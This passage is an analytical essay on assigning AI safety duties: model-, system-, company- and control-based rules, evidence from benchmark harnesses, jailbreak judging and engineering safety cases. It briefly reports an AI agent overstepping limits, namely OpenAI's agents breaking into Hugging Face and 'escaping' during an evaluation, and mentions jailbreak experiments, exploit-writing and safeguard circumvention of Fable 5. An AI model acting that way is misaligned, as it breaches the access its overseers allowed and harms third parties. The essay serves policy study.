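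Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings. He thought their essay made important points but objected to blanket statements that rule out either level. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models and testing them for misuse are still useful. Trained refusals are a good example for O'Keefe's side, because anyone who copies the model's weights copies the refusals too.

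Neither position settles who should have legal duties. An email company may be best at blocking phishing, but it could still be fair to make AI developers pay for some of the filtering. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear part of the cost that misuse imposes on others, but say there is no legal way to enforce this.

### Capability and safety need different evidence

"This model can write exploits" and "this product is safe" are different kinds of claim. In the notation used for benchmark scores, a model has a capability if its best harness brings its success rate up to a threshold δ:

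max over H of B(M, H, b, t) ≥ δ

A system is safe enough if the expected rate of serious harm, R, stays below a limit ε with the harness H, safeguards s and users u that it really has:

R(M, H, s, u) ≤ ε

Testing with one good harness can establish the capability, but establishing safety takes evidence about the whole range of likely use, and a single bad result can overturn a finding of safety. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the first formula gives the same answer for both, but the second may not because their safeguards and users differ.

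Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the second formula. It gives no reason to excuse a developer from measuring what its weights can do, and one of their recommendations depends on such measurements. They want testers to build strong attack pipelines to get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Conversely, OpenAI's finding that Astra has Critical hacking ability doesn't by itself mean that the public version of Astra is unsafe.

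Safety scores also have their own problem, because a tester can count a harmless reply as a failure. In their other experiment, Riegler and colleagues had five copies of a small model invent 225 jailbreaks each for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They then had each target's replies judged by the other company's model.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the AI judge counted as successful | 60.9% | 40.0% |
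| Attacks that produced usable harmful content, according to a human reader | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models without learning that GPT-4o was far more dangerous than Claude. The human figures come from one person who kept no record of individual decisions, but three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found GPT-4o much worse. Both models are now old, so the comparison shows a flaw in the measurement but little about current products.

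### A harness that helped one model and hurt another

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how far a bare model's safety scores carry over when the model runs in a harness. It ran six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with an opinion the user has just expressed). Each model answered the same questions directly and in three harnesses. One was a version of ReAct, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls and combined the results.

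Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of those excluded came from an older Gemini model that had answered in place of the intended one. On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but individual models showed large changes. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

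| Model | Asked directly | In map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus scored 6.5 points better than GPT-5.2 on sycophancy when the models were asked directly, but 13.6 points worse in map-reduce. A company that chose Opus for its direct score and then ran it in map-reduce would have picked the model that was more sycophantic in that setup.

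Some of map-reduce's effect arises because most of the benchmark questions are multiple-choice, and the calls that answer the sub-questions rarely include the options. In a separate experiment, Gringras tested the same safety questions in multiple-choice and open-ended versions, with a different marking method for each, and scores differed by about 5 to 20 points. Putting the options back into map-reduce recovered 40% to 91% of the loss on bias and truthfulness for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

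Gringras didn't repeat that test for sycophancy. Models gave more sycophantic answers when their sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, and Opus's sub-questions did this about twice as often as Llama 4's. That might explain why the two models moved in opposite directions, but Gringras found the pattern after the fact and doesn't claim it is the cause.

The wording of a harness's prompts mattered too. When Gringras told models to check their answers aggressively for bias, all six did worse on the bias benchmark, and Mistral lost 22 points. The models often replied that the answer couldn't be determined when the passage contained it. A harness that made the same number of calls with milder instructions changed scores by less than 4 points. So a company can make its product worse by adding a safety check, and only a test of that product would reveal the problem.

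The choice of harness explained just 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This is weak support for putting all duties on models, because Opus's loss and Llama 4's gain nearly cancel out in an average, but a company deploying Opus gets only the loss. As with the coding benchmarks, the share also depends on which models and harnesses are in the sample.

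Gringras's results are a good reason to test safety in each configuration that people will use. They don't show that harnesses generally make models less safe, since two of the three barely changed the average. They also don't cover hacking or weapons. The harnesses were simple, and Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

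### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers in aviation and medicine have decades of experience assessing both parts and whole products. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the traditional approach "downstream" because it examines a product where people will use it. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work back through the failures that could cause it. A humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it may touch frail people, but in a factory the most important precaution for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. AI developers take an "upstream" approach, testing a model for dangerous capabilities largely without regard to any particular use.

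Some engineering standards allow a part to be assessed without its final product. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice with an electric car motor. One car might have a motor for each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, which is another reason to doubt that one assessment can cover them all.

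Assessing only finished products would leave a different gap. If airlines, railways and ferry companies all ran their booking systems on the same model, a flaw in it could stop all of them at once, and no single company's assessment would reveal that risk. McDermid and colleagues would make a national AI regulator responsible for such risks and for direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections. Existing regulators would remain responsible for the products they know. For example, a maritime agency could assess an AI that plans ships' voyages, with advice from the national regulator about the model inside it.

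They also warn about safeguards that fail in the same way. Suppose a model's refusals miss 1% of attacks and a separate classifier also misses 1%. If the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the developer built the classifier from the same model and it misses exactly the same attacks, one in 100 gets through. Separate tests of the two safeguards would give the same results in both cases, so the developer has to attack the whole system to tell them apart.

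In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), McDermid, Jia, Habli and colleagues call for a whole-system safety case even when the AI is general-purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI could write one for ChatGPT, but an open-weight developer would struggle because it doesn't know what systems other people will build with the model.

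### Duties that follow control and foresight

A law could also assign accountability according to who actually controls what, whatever the contracts say. Cobbe, Veale and Singh proposed this in 2023, according to Riegler and colleagues' summary of their work. They argued that companies in an AI supply chain see little beyond the companies they deal with directly. The developer doesn't know exactly how customers use its model, and the customers don't know how the developer trained it. Neither has all the knowledge and control needed to make the product comply with the law.

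The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already applies a version of this idea. It treats a company as a manufacturer if the company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

Riegler and colleagues add that whoever has the duty should be able to foresee what the system will do. One condition can be met without the other when someone builds a much better harness after a model's release.

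| | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's control | Can monitor use, add filters and close accounts | None over copies that others already have |
| Developer's foresight | Can expect better harnesses, and may see their effects in customers' use | Can expect better harnesses, but can't watch them in use |
| Harness builder's control | Over the harness, for as long as the developer allows access | Over the harness and a copy of the weights |
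| Harness builder's foresight | Can test the whole system | Can test the whole system |

In the invented hospital example, a start-up's harness doubled a model's success rate. The start-up would be the first to know about the increase, but the model's developer could find out from its logs and then block the attacks, so it makes sense for both to have duties. AgentFlow used an open-weight model, whose developer could neither see the search nor stop it. AgentFlow's team controlled the whole system. The team couldn't know which harness its program would come up with, but it was looking for flaws in Chrome and could foresee finding some. A duty based on foresight would have to cover foreseeable kinds of result, because nobody can predict the details.

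A developer could easily escape its duties by publishing a model's weights if those duties ended when its control did. To avoid this, Riegler and colleagues ask developers to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly before releasing it if they will have no control over it afterwards. They also want developers to publish capability results as lower bounds, state the test conditions, and keep monitoring the models they host.

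Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a duty for another party, the company that hosts a model, which would have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse whether the weights are open or closed. They argue that it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of queries than each query as it arrives. The monitoring would cover people who rent a hosted open-weight model, but not someone who runs the weights on their own computers.

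Control is harder to prove than training compute. A developer can add up its compute, but in a dispute the start-up, the developer and the host could each say that one of the others was in control. A foresight test may also reward ignorance, since a builder who never tests a harness can claim not to have known what it would do. The legal standard would have to be what a competent builder would have found. Developers have a similar reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have outsiders lead the search.

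### How each kind of duty would have handled the cases

The final table compares simple versions of four rules:

- Under a model-based rule, a developer tests each frontier model before release and again after major retraining.
- Under a system-based rule, anyone who sells a system or uses one at work assesses it with its harness and safeguards.
- Under a company-based rule, the largest AI developers report major new capabilities in any of their models or systems.
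- Under a control-based rule, each party assesses what it controls and could reasonably foresee.

"Caught" means the rule would have led someone to find or report the important fact. "Wrongly caught" means it would have burdened someone for little benefit. The entries assume everyone obeys the rules, which attackers won't. They also make the control-based rule look better than it is, because saying afterwards who was in control is much easier than writing a law that identifies them beforehand.

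| Case | Model-based | System-based | Company-based | Control-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview writes 181 exploits in a simple harness | Caught before release | Caught once Anthropic or a partner uses it at work | Caught | Caught before release |
| Claude Code raises Opus 4.5 from 42.2% to 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard | Missed if Anthropic tests only in a weaker harness | Caught in the assessment of Claude Code | Caught if the gain counts as major | Caught, because Anthropic controls both parts |
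| A pipeline around a very small model finds nine of nine planted flaws | Missed, because the model is too small | Wrongly caught if officials take the score as a sign of real hacking skill | Missed | Caught, if the builders must report what the handmade parts contributed |
| AgentFlow finds ten flaws in Chrome with an open-weight model | Missed unless the developer's own tests bring out the skill | Caught unless the law exempts research | Missed | Caught, with the main duty on AgentFlow's team |
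| The Lyon company's agent ranks job applicants unfairly | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught, with the main duty on the Lyon company |
| A start-up's harness doubles a model's success against a simulated hospital | Missed | Caught if the assessment covers hacking | Missed | Caught by the start-up, and perhaps later by the developer |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | Too late, because the harm happens during testing | Caught if internal tests count as use at work | Caught if OpenAI reports the ability before the test | Caught if OpenAI could have foreseen the escape |
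| Researchers get around Fable 5's safeguards | Missed, and a limit on the weights would wrongly catch Mythos 5's approved users | Caught for Fable 5 alone | Missed unless reports also cover safeguards | Caught, because Anthropic controls the classifiers |
| A weak model takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Wrongly caught if the rule uses a compute threshold | Depends on how people use it | Nothing to report | A short test is enough |
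| A company sells a tool that summarises meetings | Correctly left alone | Wrongly caught unless the rule exempts low-risk uses | Correctly left alone | A light duty at most |
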